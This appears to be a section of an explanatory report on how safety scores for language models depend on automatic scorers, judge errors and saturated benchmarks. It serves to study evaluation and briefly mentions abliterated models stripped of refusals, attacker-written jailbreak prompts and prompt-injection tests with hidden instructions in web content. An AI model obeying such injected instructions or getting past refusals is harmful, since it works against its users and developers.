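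This advantage depends on the errors affecting both models equally, and a view shared among annotators can easily break that condition. Suppose that on 100 contested items, model A changes the subject 40 times and model B gives partial help 20 times, and both refuse the rest. Annotators who accept a change of subject would count no failures for A and 20 for B, while those who consider it unsafe would count 40 for A and 20 for B. The two groups would rank the models in opposite orders even if the annotators within each group agreed perfectly.

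## How automatic scorers change the result

A single automatic scorer applies one interpretation of "unsafe" to every answer. Its definition of harm and its mistakes directly affect the safety score, without the record of disagreement that labels from several human annotators can provide.

### What each kind of scorer counts as unsafe

Word matching, the simplest method, counts any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe. Because it detects missing refusals rather than harm, it also counts a harmless change of subject or a string of nonsense as unsafe.

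A trained classifier learns from labeled answers. Examples include HarmBench's classifier, which is built on Meta's Llama-2-13B model, and Meta's LlamaGuard models. What a classifier counts as unsafe depends on its training labels, which may follow a different policy from the benchmark's.

A judge model follows written instructions, so an evaluator can change the definition it applies without retraining it. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared all use judge models, but with very different instructions.

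| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | The answer raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | The answer gets 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy-violating compliance |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | The answer contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing |
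| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | The answer responds to the question at some level |

Suppose a user asks how to get someone's personal details over the phone, and the model replies: "I can't help with that. Scammers often pretend to be a bank, so hang up and call the number on your card." Word matching passes this reply because of its first sentence. A judge that looks for specific harmful details would probably pass it too. A judge that checks whether the model responded at some level would probably flag it, and one that checks for ethical concerns could go either way. Each verdict can be correct under that scorer's definition.

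Written instructions don't fully determine what a judge model flags. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, though the altered definitions required them to change more than 15%. Leaving out the definition barely affected their accuracy under the standard policy. The judges had evidently understood the definitions, because they adapted more than twice as well when asked to sort the same texts into "class 1" and "class 2" with no mention of safety.

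These experiments mostly concerned prompts, but Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern for answers. An evaluator who writes an unusual policy into the judge's instructions may therefore get verdicts that follow the developer's policy instead.

### Five prompt sets under five scorers

To measure how much the scorer matters, Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of the five benchmarks' prompt sets with each of the five scorers, giving 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four popular instruction-tuned models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six widely downloaded fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled that same answer, so differences between scorers on one prompt set can't come from the models' behaviour.

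The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled 97.4% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe. For the same answers, the rate was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near 100% on the other prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it from their rankings because it leaves so little room for models to differ. The StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI scorers all use GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions, scale and threshold can change the result considerably even with the same judge model.

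Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The evidence for a general rule is weak, though, because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models and the one-sided p-value was 0.05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The difference was largest for the abliterated and specialised models and smaller for the standard instruction-tuned ones.

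The size of the scorer effect also depended on how the benchmark's builders chose the prompts. Scorers agreed most on prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which were chosen for having specific answers, and least on prompts from HarmEval, which were chosen for toxic wording. JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable rates across prompt sets, probably because it requires specific harmful details.

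The models' ranking also changed between combinations, but mostly in the middle. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 changed rank more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6, and one finance model's rank varied over nine positions.

These rank changes combine the effects of scorers and prompts, and some are probably due to chance, since each model gave only one answer per prompt. But customers usually choose between models of similar safety, for which the ranking was least reliable. They rarely choose between models as different as Gemma-2 and one altered to stop it refusing.

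### False alarms when unsafe answers are rare

Even a scorer with the right definition makes mistakes. If $p$ is the true unsafe rate, the measured rate $r$ is on average

$$r = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term is the unsafe answers that the scorer catches, and the second is the safe answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. For models A and B, whose true unsafe rates are 1% and 3%, the measured rates are

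$$r_A = 0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.03 = 0.0387,$$
$$r_B = 0.03 \times 0.90 + 0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.0561.$$

Model A appears to give unsafe answers 3.9% of the time and model B 5.6%. B's true rate is three times A's, but its measured rate is less than one and a half times as high. Of 500 answers from A, the scorer flags about 19, and only 4 or 5 of those (about 23%) are truly unsafe.

With 500 items per model, the measured gap is about 1.3 standard errors, compared with 2.3 for a perfect scorer. The chance of detecting the gap falls from about 62% to 25%, and reaching 80% power takes about 2,300 items per model instead of 765. Most of the lost power is due to false alarms.

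| Sensitivity | Specificity | A's measured rate | B's measured rate | Share of A's flagged answers that are unsafe | Items per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 765 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 100% | 850 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 48% | 1,330 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.9% | 5.6% | 23% | 2,300 |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 25% | 1,950 |

Catching every unsafe answer would save about 350 items. Cutting the false alarm rate from 3% to 1% would save nearly 1,000, because safe answers greatly outnumber unsafe ones.

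Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the scorer's quality here. The scorer in the example labels about 97% of model A's answers correctly, but a program that passed every answer without reading it would be right 99% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) similarly found, for 21 judge models on general benchmarks, that exact-match agreement, the usual way to validate a judge, overstates how well the judge discriminates because it ignores agreement by chance.

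False alarms can also make a model appear to exceed a safety limit. If the acceptable unsafe rate is 5%, model B's true rate of 3% meets the limit, but its measured rate of 5.6% does not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true unsafe rate at which false alarms and missed unsafe responses cancel. For this scorer it is $0.03/(0.03+0.10)$, or about 23%. The scorer overstates the unsafe rate of models below that point and understates it for models above it.

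Tests that make many attempts at each request are especially vulnerable to scorer errors, because some of them count a request as a failure if the scorer flags any one answer. If its errors were independent, a scorer that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would flag at least one of 100 safe answers about 95% of the time.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

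$$\hat p = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models. For model A, the formula gives $(0.0387 - 0.03)/0.87 = 0.01$, the true rate, and for model B it gives 0.03.

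The correction removes the average error but doesn't restore the lost power. It divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.87, so the gap is still 1.3 standard errors. The correction can also produce a negative unsafe rate. For model A, this would happen in about 13% of 500-item runs, because the scorer would flag fewer than 15 answers, which is less than the 3% it would flag if every answer were safe.

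In practice, the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. They come from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the scorer have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. With unsafe answers as the class of interest, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_u} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_s}\right],$$

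where $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $J = s + c - 1$. The calibration set contains $m_u$ unsafe and $m_s$ safe answers.

When $p$ is 1%, the factor $p^2$ makes the sensitivity term tiny, while the specificity term keeps almost its full size. If the calibration set has 200 safe answers, uncertainty about the specificity adds nearly twice as much variance as the 500-item test itself. The standard error of model A's corrected rate is then about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate of 1%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an example from outside safety, a film dataset where the specificity estimate was based on only three labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

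Calibration requires human labels, so people could label the test answers instead. Lee and colleagues compare the two options and find that a judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. Their formula implies that, for the same number of human labels, labelling model A's answers directly gives an estimate with about a quarter of the variance of the corrected estimate, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. This assumes that the calibration set is a large random sample. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.3% before calibrating it became the better use of the annotators' time.

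When failures are rare, people can save work by rechecking only the flagged answers. In the example, they would read about 47 of the 1,000 answers from models A and B. If they made no mistakes, the confirmed rates would be 0.9% and 2.7%, and reaching 80% power would take about 850 items per model. Rechecking removes the false alarms but does not recover the 10% of unsafe answers that the scorer missed.

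Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model meets a limit by converting the limit instead of the measured rate. With the example scorer, a 5% limit on the true rate becomes a 7.35% limit on the measured rate ($0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.03$). They then lower this cutoff to allow for chance variation in both the test and the calibration set.

With 500 test answers and a calibration set of 50 unsafe and 950 safe answers, the cutoff falls to about 5.2%. Model A would usually pass and model B usually would not, although both are below the true limit. Feng and colleagues show that a model that exceeds the limit rarely passes the test, but also find that the test has much less power than one with known error rates. The test works better than using the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

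### When a judge's errors differ between models

These calculations assume that the scorer makes errors at the same rates on both models. Suppose its specificity is 0.97 on model A's answers and 0.99 on model B's, perhaps because A's refusals are long and discuss the dangerous topic while B's are short. B's measured rate is then 3.7%, slightly below A's 3.9%. Correcting both rates with a specificity of 0.97 gives 1.0% for A and 0.8% for B, so B looks safer even though it is less safe. A larger test would make this wrong ranking look more certain. A difference of 1.8 percentage points in specificity would eliminate the measured gap.

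Calibrating a judge once and using the result for every model saves on human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the calibration set and the test have different true rates, provided that the judge's errors depend only on the true label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when this condition fails. It uses exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so the models' true scores are known.

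On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Under the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma's score was 12.7 points lower. Applying a shared correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points lower. $J$ was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was far better at grading Qwen's answers. Both values were also much lower than the 0.87 in the running example. Because the correction divides by $J$, a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch.

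Correcting each model separately avoids this bias but can leave the difference between models very uncertain. In Fiedler's biology comparison, separate correction gave an interval from 64 points lower to 53 points higher. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem when comparing two experimental conditions, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

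An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which starts from human labels on a sample of each model's answers. In the version that Fiedler favours, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the unsafe rate according to people, $r_{\text{all}}$ and $r_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's rates on all answers and on the sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves roughly the human estimate. This method found the right direction in the biology comparison, although its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times too large.

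For rare failures, prediction-powered inference is safe to use but saves little human labelling. With the example scorer, the best weight for model A is about 0.23, and even an unlimited number of judge labels would reduce the variance of the human estimate by only about 20%. Lee and colleagues show that the standard version is biased if the human-labelled sample has a different unsafe rate from the full set, in which case the evaluator must reweight the sample.

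*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives direct evidence that safety scorers are more accurate on some models than on others. People labelled 6,642 answers that one classifier had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The answers came from four open models under several kinds of attack. The researchers then tested four other scorers on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For plain harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also differed between categories of harm.

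These accuracies don't apply to answers in general, because the sample left out everything the first classifier had passed, including the many obvious refusals. But a safety score near 99% depends on the few answers the scorer flags, so poor accuracy on them matters. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. When the other judges had labelled an answer wrongly, the remaining judge was right well under half the time, which suggests that the judges share many mistakes.

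### Apologies and other misleading cues

Such differences probably arise partly because models have different writing styles. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge can learn to associate apologies with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this by asking 11 judge models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the second answer was a copy of the first with an apologetic refusal added at the start. The harmful content was the same, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most judges favoured the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

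Later papers often quote the figure from this test, a shift in preferences of "up to 98%", but it comes only from these nearly identical pairs. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges. One judge, Command R, moved 8 points against the apologetic answers. The order of the two answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points, while rewording an answer to make it longer had little effect.

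Judges that agreed more with human annotators weren't consistently harder to mislead, so high agreement alone can't rule out this weakness. Panels of several judges reduced the effect of such cues but didn't eliminate it. The judges in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also measured preferences between two answers, not pass-or-fail labels, so its figures can't be used directly in the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) comes closer to what the formula needs, because it tested four trained classifiers on answers in different styles and reported missed unsafe answers separately from false alarms.

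If the preference for apologies carries over to pass-or-fail labels, the judge would miss a larger share of the harmful responses from models that apologise and then comply. Such a model would appear safer than an equally harmful one that complies without apologising.

### Ambiguous answers from small models

Some scorers have a middle label for answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied how this label affects the scores of 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks, four of them scored by judges. They gave harmful answers 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1, and averaged the results.

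This average can give the same score to very different models. A model that refuses half of the requests and fully complies with the other half scores 0.5, and so does a model that writes only nonsense. The second model would rank at the top if ambiguous answers counted as safe and at the bottom if they counted as harmful.

Ambiguous answers were common on most of the benchmarks. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labelled 55% of the answers from 16 of the models ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous answers counted as safe, as harmful, as something in between, or not at all. This choice alone changed a typical model's rank by about seven positions, with the same answers and labels. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, GPT-4o labelled only 6% of the answers ambiguous, and ranks varied by less than one position on average.

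Ambiguous labels were more common for less fluent and less coherent answers, and for models without instruction tuning. A score based on many such labels therefore partly measures how well a model writes. On AIR-Bench, one of the five benchmarks, models with at least 7 billion parameters had far fewer ambiguous labels, so this problem is probably much smaller for the leading models.

The measured rate of harmful answers also depended on the judge. Of the same 6,400 HarmBench answers, GPT-4o labelled 6.8% harmful and Llama 3.1 405B labelled 15.6% harmful. The two judges gave the same label 75% of the time. For 4% of answers, one judge chose "safe" and the other "harmful", and Llama nearly always chose "harmful" (261 cases, against 2). On Simple Safety Tests, the judges contradicted each other in this way on 11% of answers, but the disagreements were split about evenly between the two directions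 and so partly cancelled out.

Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers, which is easy and useful. They also propose multiplying the average score by the share of answers that aren't ambiguous. This adjusted score is harder to interpret, because a model that writes only nonsense gets 0, the same as one that complies with every harmful request.

### How to check a judge

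*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide mostly covers capability tests. In safety tests, a representative sample works well for estimating the judge's specificity, but it contains too few unsafe answers to estimate sensitivity precisely. A random sample of 1,000 answers from model A would contain about 10 unsafe ones. If the judge catches 9 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 60% to 98%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to 83% to 94%, but a random sample would need about 10,000 answers from model A to include 100 unsafe ones.

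A more practical plan is to have people label every answer the judge flags, every answer a different type of scorer flags, and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator can then weight each group by its share of all answers. Labelling only the answers the judge flagged would show how many are false alarms, but not how many unsafe answers it missed. The second scorer helps find those missed answers, except the ones both scorers miss.

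The answers used to test a judge should come from current models. Older, less safe models produce unsafe answers more readily, but many of those will be blatant, and a judge that catches all of them may still miss partial help inside a polite refusal. Khan and Hadfield-Menell warn that judges can become less accurate as models produce longer explanations and more nuanced refusals. They recommend checking judges repeatedly, with specific tests for wordy answers and for refusals that include explanations.

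A judge also needs to be checked separately on each category of harm, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories of equal size, and a judge has a specificity of 99.5% in nine of them and 74.5% in the tenth. Its average specificity is 97%, as in the running example. But in the tenth category, a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 26%.

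For comparisons between models, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, along with the difference in $J$ and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using one correction for both models, while one that includes zero is weaker reassurance, because the calibration set may be too small to detect a difference. In the running example, a difference in specificity of 1.8 percentage points could hide the whole gap between models A and B. Measuring the difference to within that amount takes about 700 safe answers from each model.

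A judge's sensitivity matters even when it flags nothing. If a judge that catches every unsafe answer finds none among 500, the 95% upper limit on the true unsafe rate is 0.6%. If the judge catches only half of all unsafe answers, the same result gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

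## How benchmarks stop separating the leading models

A benchmark cannot separate models that pass almost every item, even if its scoring is free of errors. Developers usually respond by building a harder benchmark. Whether they should drop the old one depends on why the scores have bunched together and whether the benchmark is used to rank models or to check that they meet a threshold.

### Saturation and stagnation

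*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are that close but not near that level, the benchmark is stagnated. On the mathematics benchmark Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which is saturation. On LiveBench, a general benchmark whose questions change regularly, the top five scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another, which looks more like stagnation.

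Stagnant benchmarks, unlike saturated ones, still have room for higher scores, so scores can rise again when developers find a better kind of model. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on the study, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, as an example.

The highest score a model should get on a safety benchmark can be below 100%. If 2% of the items are harmless questions mislabelled as harmful, for example, a model can score above 98% only by refusing some of those harmless questions.

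Saturation is welcome when the models have mastered what the benchmark was built to measure, but it can also mean that the test has become too insensitive to show differences that still exist. The scores look the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to collect more evidence, such as new items of the same kind, rewordings of the old ones, or more answers to each. If hardly any failures turn up, the models have probably solved that kind of request, but if some models fail much more often than others, the test was insensitive. Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues revealed such a difference between two models that had scored the same on one answer per item.

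Scores can also crowd at the unsafe end, as they did with the ForbiddenQuestions scorer.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the scores of the five best models on a leaderboard, $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_5$, because most of the leaderboards they used list only about five to seven recent and highly capable models. Each score gets a standard error,

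$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of items. This is the usual formula for a share, except that an "effective" number of items replaces the real one. With the default $\alpha = 0.5$, 400 items count as 20 and 10,000 count as 100. With $\alpha = 1$ every item counts in full, and with $\alpha = 0$ the size of the test makes no difference.

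The next step is to divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_1)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(s_5)^2}.$$

The saturation index is then $S = \exp(-R^2)$. It is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

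Take a safety benchmark with 400 items on which the best model scores 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.97. The two values of $s(1-s)$ are 0.0099 and 0.0291, which add up to 0.039. With the default setting,

$$R^2 = \frac{0.02^2}{0.039/20} \approx 0.205, \qquad S = e^{-0.205} \approx 0.81,$$

so the benchmark is highly saturated. If all 400 items count, $R^2$ is about 4.1 and the index falls to 0.017, which is low saturation. With $\alpha = 0$, the index is 0.99, or very high. The same five scores on the same items can thus land in three different bins.

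### Why the choice of α matters so much

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. When they changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. 23.3% stayed when they changed it to 0, and 48.3% stayed when they used the top three models instead of the top five. They put more weight on the ranking of benchmarks by saturation, which hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. They also report that most benchmarks that changed bins moved only to a neighbouring one.

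Some changes are much larger, however. The last two columns of this table come from recalculating the index with $\alpha = 1$, using the figures Akhtar and colleagues published for five example benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index at α = 0.5 | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
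| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | Under 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | Under 0.0001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from high to very low saturation. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, is in the low-saturation bin by default, but its $R$ of 1.23 is below 1.96, the threshold Akhtar and colleagues use for telling models apart. By the ordinary formula, the first- and fifth-ranked models on this test are nearly nine standard errors apart.

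The default is meant to handle benchmarks that range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Akhtar and colleagues worried that, without it, the largest would have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated however close the scores were. But larger tests do measure more precisely. If the scores of 0.99 and 0.97 came from 10,000 independent items, they would be about ten standard errors apart, yet the benchmark would still count as moderately saturated under the default index, at 0.36. In design-effect terms, the default treats 10,000 items as only 100 independent ones. That may be right for a test built from a few templates, but the default makes the same assumption for every benchmark of that size.

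Setting $\alpha$ to 1 causes a different problem, because the index compares the best and worst of five scores, which differ by chance even among equal models. If five models were equally good and their failures unrelated, their best and worst scores would typically be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart. The index at $\alpha = 1$ would then be about 0.08, or "low saturation", even though there would be no real differences between the models to detect. On 400 items, the default would give a more sensible 0.88.

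For a single safety benchmark, testing the gap between the first and fifth models directly is clearer than using the index. The threshold has to account for choosing these two models because their scores are the highest and lowest of the five. If all five models were equally safe, the gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time, and a threshold of about 2.7 would reduce this error rate to 5%. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on 400 items are 2.0 standard errors apart, so they aren't good evidence of a difference. A paired comparison may still show one if the verdict on each item is available.

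The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues define the ceiling as the best score so far, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. If the five models in the 400-item example scored between 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the default index would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, because scores near 0.5 vary more by chance. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best models miss about a fifth of the marks.

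### Half of 60 benchmarks, but only one about safety

With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The 29 probably include some stagnated benchmarks because of how the index works, and the number would change with $\alpha$.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The top two saturation bins held 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and number of items had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with number of items is partly built into the formula for the saturation index, which gives a lower value for the same scores when a benchmark has more items.

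Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data, and they advise benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice may be sound, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy made no difference and half of all benchmarks were saturated, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the 4 were saturated, so even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Secrecy is also meant to keep test items out of training data. A private benchmark can saturate and still be a more valid test than a public one whose items the models have memorised.

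In the study, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after long use. This is a correlation, and experts may have chosen harder subjects. Saturation did not clearly differ between benchmarks that ask for written answers and those that use multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

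Only one of the 60, AIR-Bench, is a dedicated safety benchmark. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, is related to safety but doesn't measure whether they help with harmful requests. Nearly all the others test knowledge, reasoning, language or programming. The figure of 29 in 60 therefore doesn't estimate what share of safety benchmarks are saturated.

A mathematics benchmark usually starts out hard and saturates as models improve. But a new safety benchmark made up of plainly worded harmful requests can be nearly saturated on the day it appears, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests before release. A safety benchmark's age may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it is saturated.

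The selection rules also made safety tests less likely to be included. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and all needed public documentation and an up-to-date leaderboard. Developers' internal refusal tests don't meet these conditions, but their history is more direct evidence of saturation in safety testing.

### How OpenAI replaced its refusal tests

The system card for OpenAI's 2024 model o1 already reported scores between 0.99 and 1 on the standard refusal test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that recent models were close to perfect on the company's standard set of disallowed requests. The set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes, according to the card, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results soon. The two differences the card discussed, both on requests for personal data, were small, went in opposite directions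 and were not statistically significant.

The replacement was Production Benchmarks, a harder set that OpenAI had introduced shortly before with its ChatGPT agent. It consists mostly of conversations with several rounds. On this set, gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did significantly better than its predecessor GPT-4o on requests for illicit help, both violent and non-violent. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged the violations to be of low severity. With the harder set, the scores again differed enough to show that the new model was safer in some ways and less safe in others.

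The same system card also shows that differences near the ceiling are easy to overlook. On jailbreaks that asked for help with non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.995 and its predecessor, o3, scored 0.985. OpenAI described the two models as generally on par, but their unsafe rates were 0.5% and 1.5%, a threefold difference. On violent requests, the unsafe rates were 0.1% and 0.8%. GPT-5's model scored higher in all four categories. The threefold difference could be due to chance if the test used too few prompts. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,550 prompts per model if the models answered separate sets.

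By September 2026, OpenAI had moved further towards hard cases. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built the Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It now describes the conversations as representative of challenging examples from production data, whereas a year earlier it had called them "representative of production data". A reader who took the earlier description literally could have mistaken the scores for failure rates in normal use.

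OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores between system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It retests older models for each new table, sometimes using later versions than it first released. This makes comparisons within a table fairer, but the published scores from o1 to GPT-6 Astra do not form a reliable trend.

Tests for prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions for the model, went through the same cycle faster. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them. It had already introduced replacements with GPT-5.6, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On the replacement test for instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the share that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99%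 on the test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI already considers that test saturated.

Anthropic has made its tests harder too, and has reported results on higher-difficulty requests since Claude Opus 4.6. Its standard results need care when compared over time, because the languages tested have changed. The 2025 harmless response rate for Claude Opus 4.1 is for English prompts, while the September 2026 rates for five models compared without a system prompt cover seven languages. All five later rates are lower, but because of this difference they are not evidence that the newer models are less safe.

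### What happens when builders select items that older models fail

Choosing items that existing models fail is the quickest way to restore the spread in scores, but it also changes what the score measures. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, and its current model gives unsafe answers to 100 of them. The developer makes these 100 into a new benchmark and tests several other models on it.

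| Model | Unsafe answers to all 10,000 prompts | Unsafe answers to the 100 selected prompts | Score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Successor that shares half of these failures | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Rival whose failures are unrelated | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Less safe rival whose failures are unrelated | 300 | 3 | 97% |

The first three models are equally safe in ordinary use, but their scores range from 0% to 99%. The less safe rival fails three times as often as the successor but scores 47 points higher. The benchmark mainly measures how many of the current model's faults a model shares. A successor could score 100% by fixing all 100 failures, even if it acquired 100 new ones elsewhere.

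For example, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models, then ran the prompts on those models and on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Some of Astra's lead could therefore come from how OpenAI made the test. The lead is still useful evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but its size doesn't show how much safer Astra is against attacks designed for Astra.

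Chance also distorts scores on prompts selected because the current model failed them. Suppose the model failed 100 prompts, 50 that always draw an unsafe answer and 50 that rarely do. If the developer runs the unchanged model on those prompts again, it will fail only about 50 and appear to have improved from 0% to 50%. Retesting the old model alongside the new one, as OpenAI does, removes this false improvement from the comparison.

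Scorer errors also accumulate in a set chosen this way. When a model's unsafe rate is 1%, about three quarters of the answers flagged by the scorer in the earlier example are false alarms. Unless people check the flagged answers, most of the "hard cases" would be prompts on which the scorer made a mistake. If it makes similar mistakes on other models' answers to the same prompts, the benchmark will look difficult for every model but mostly measure the scorer's errors.

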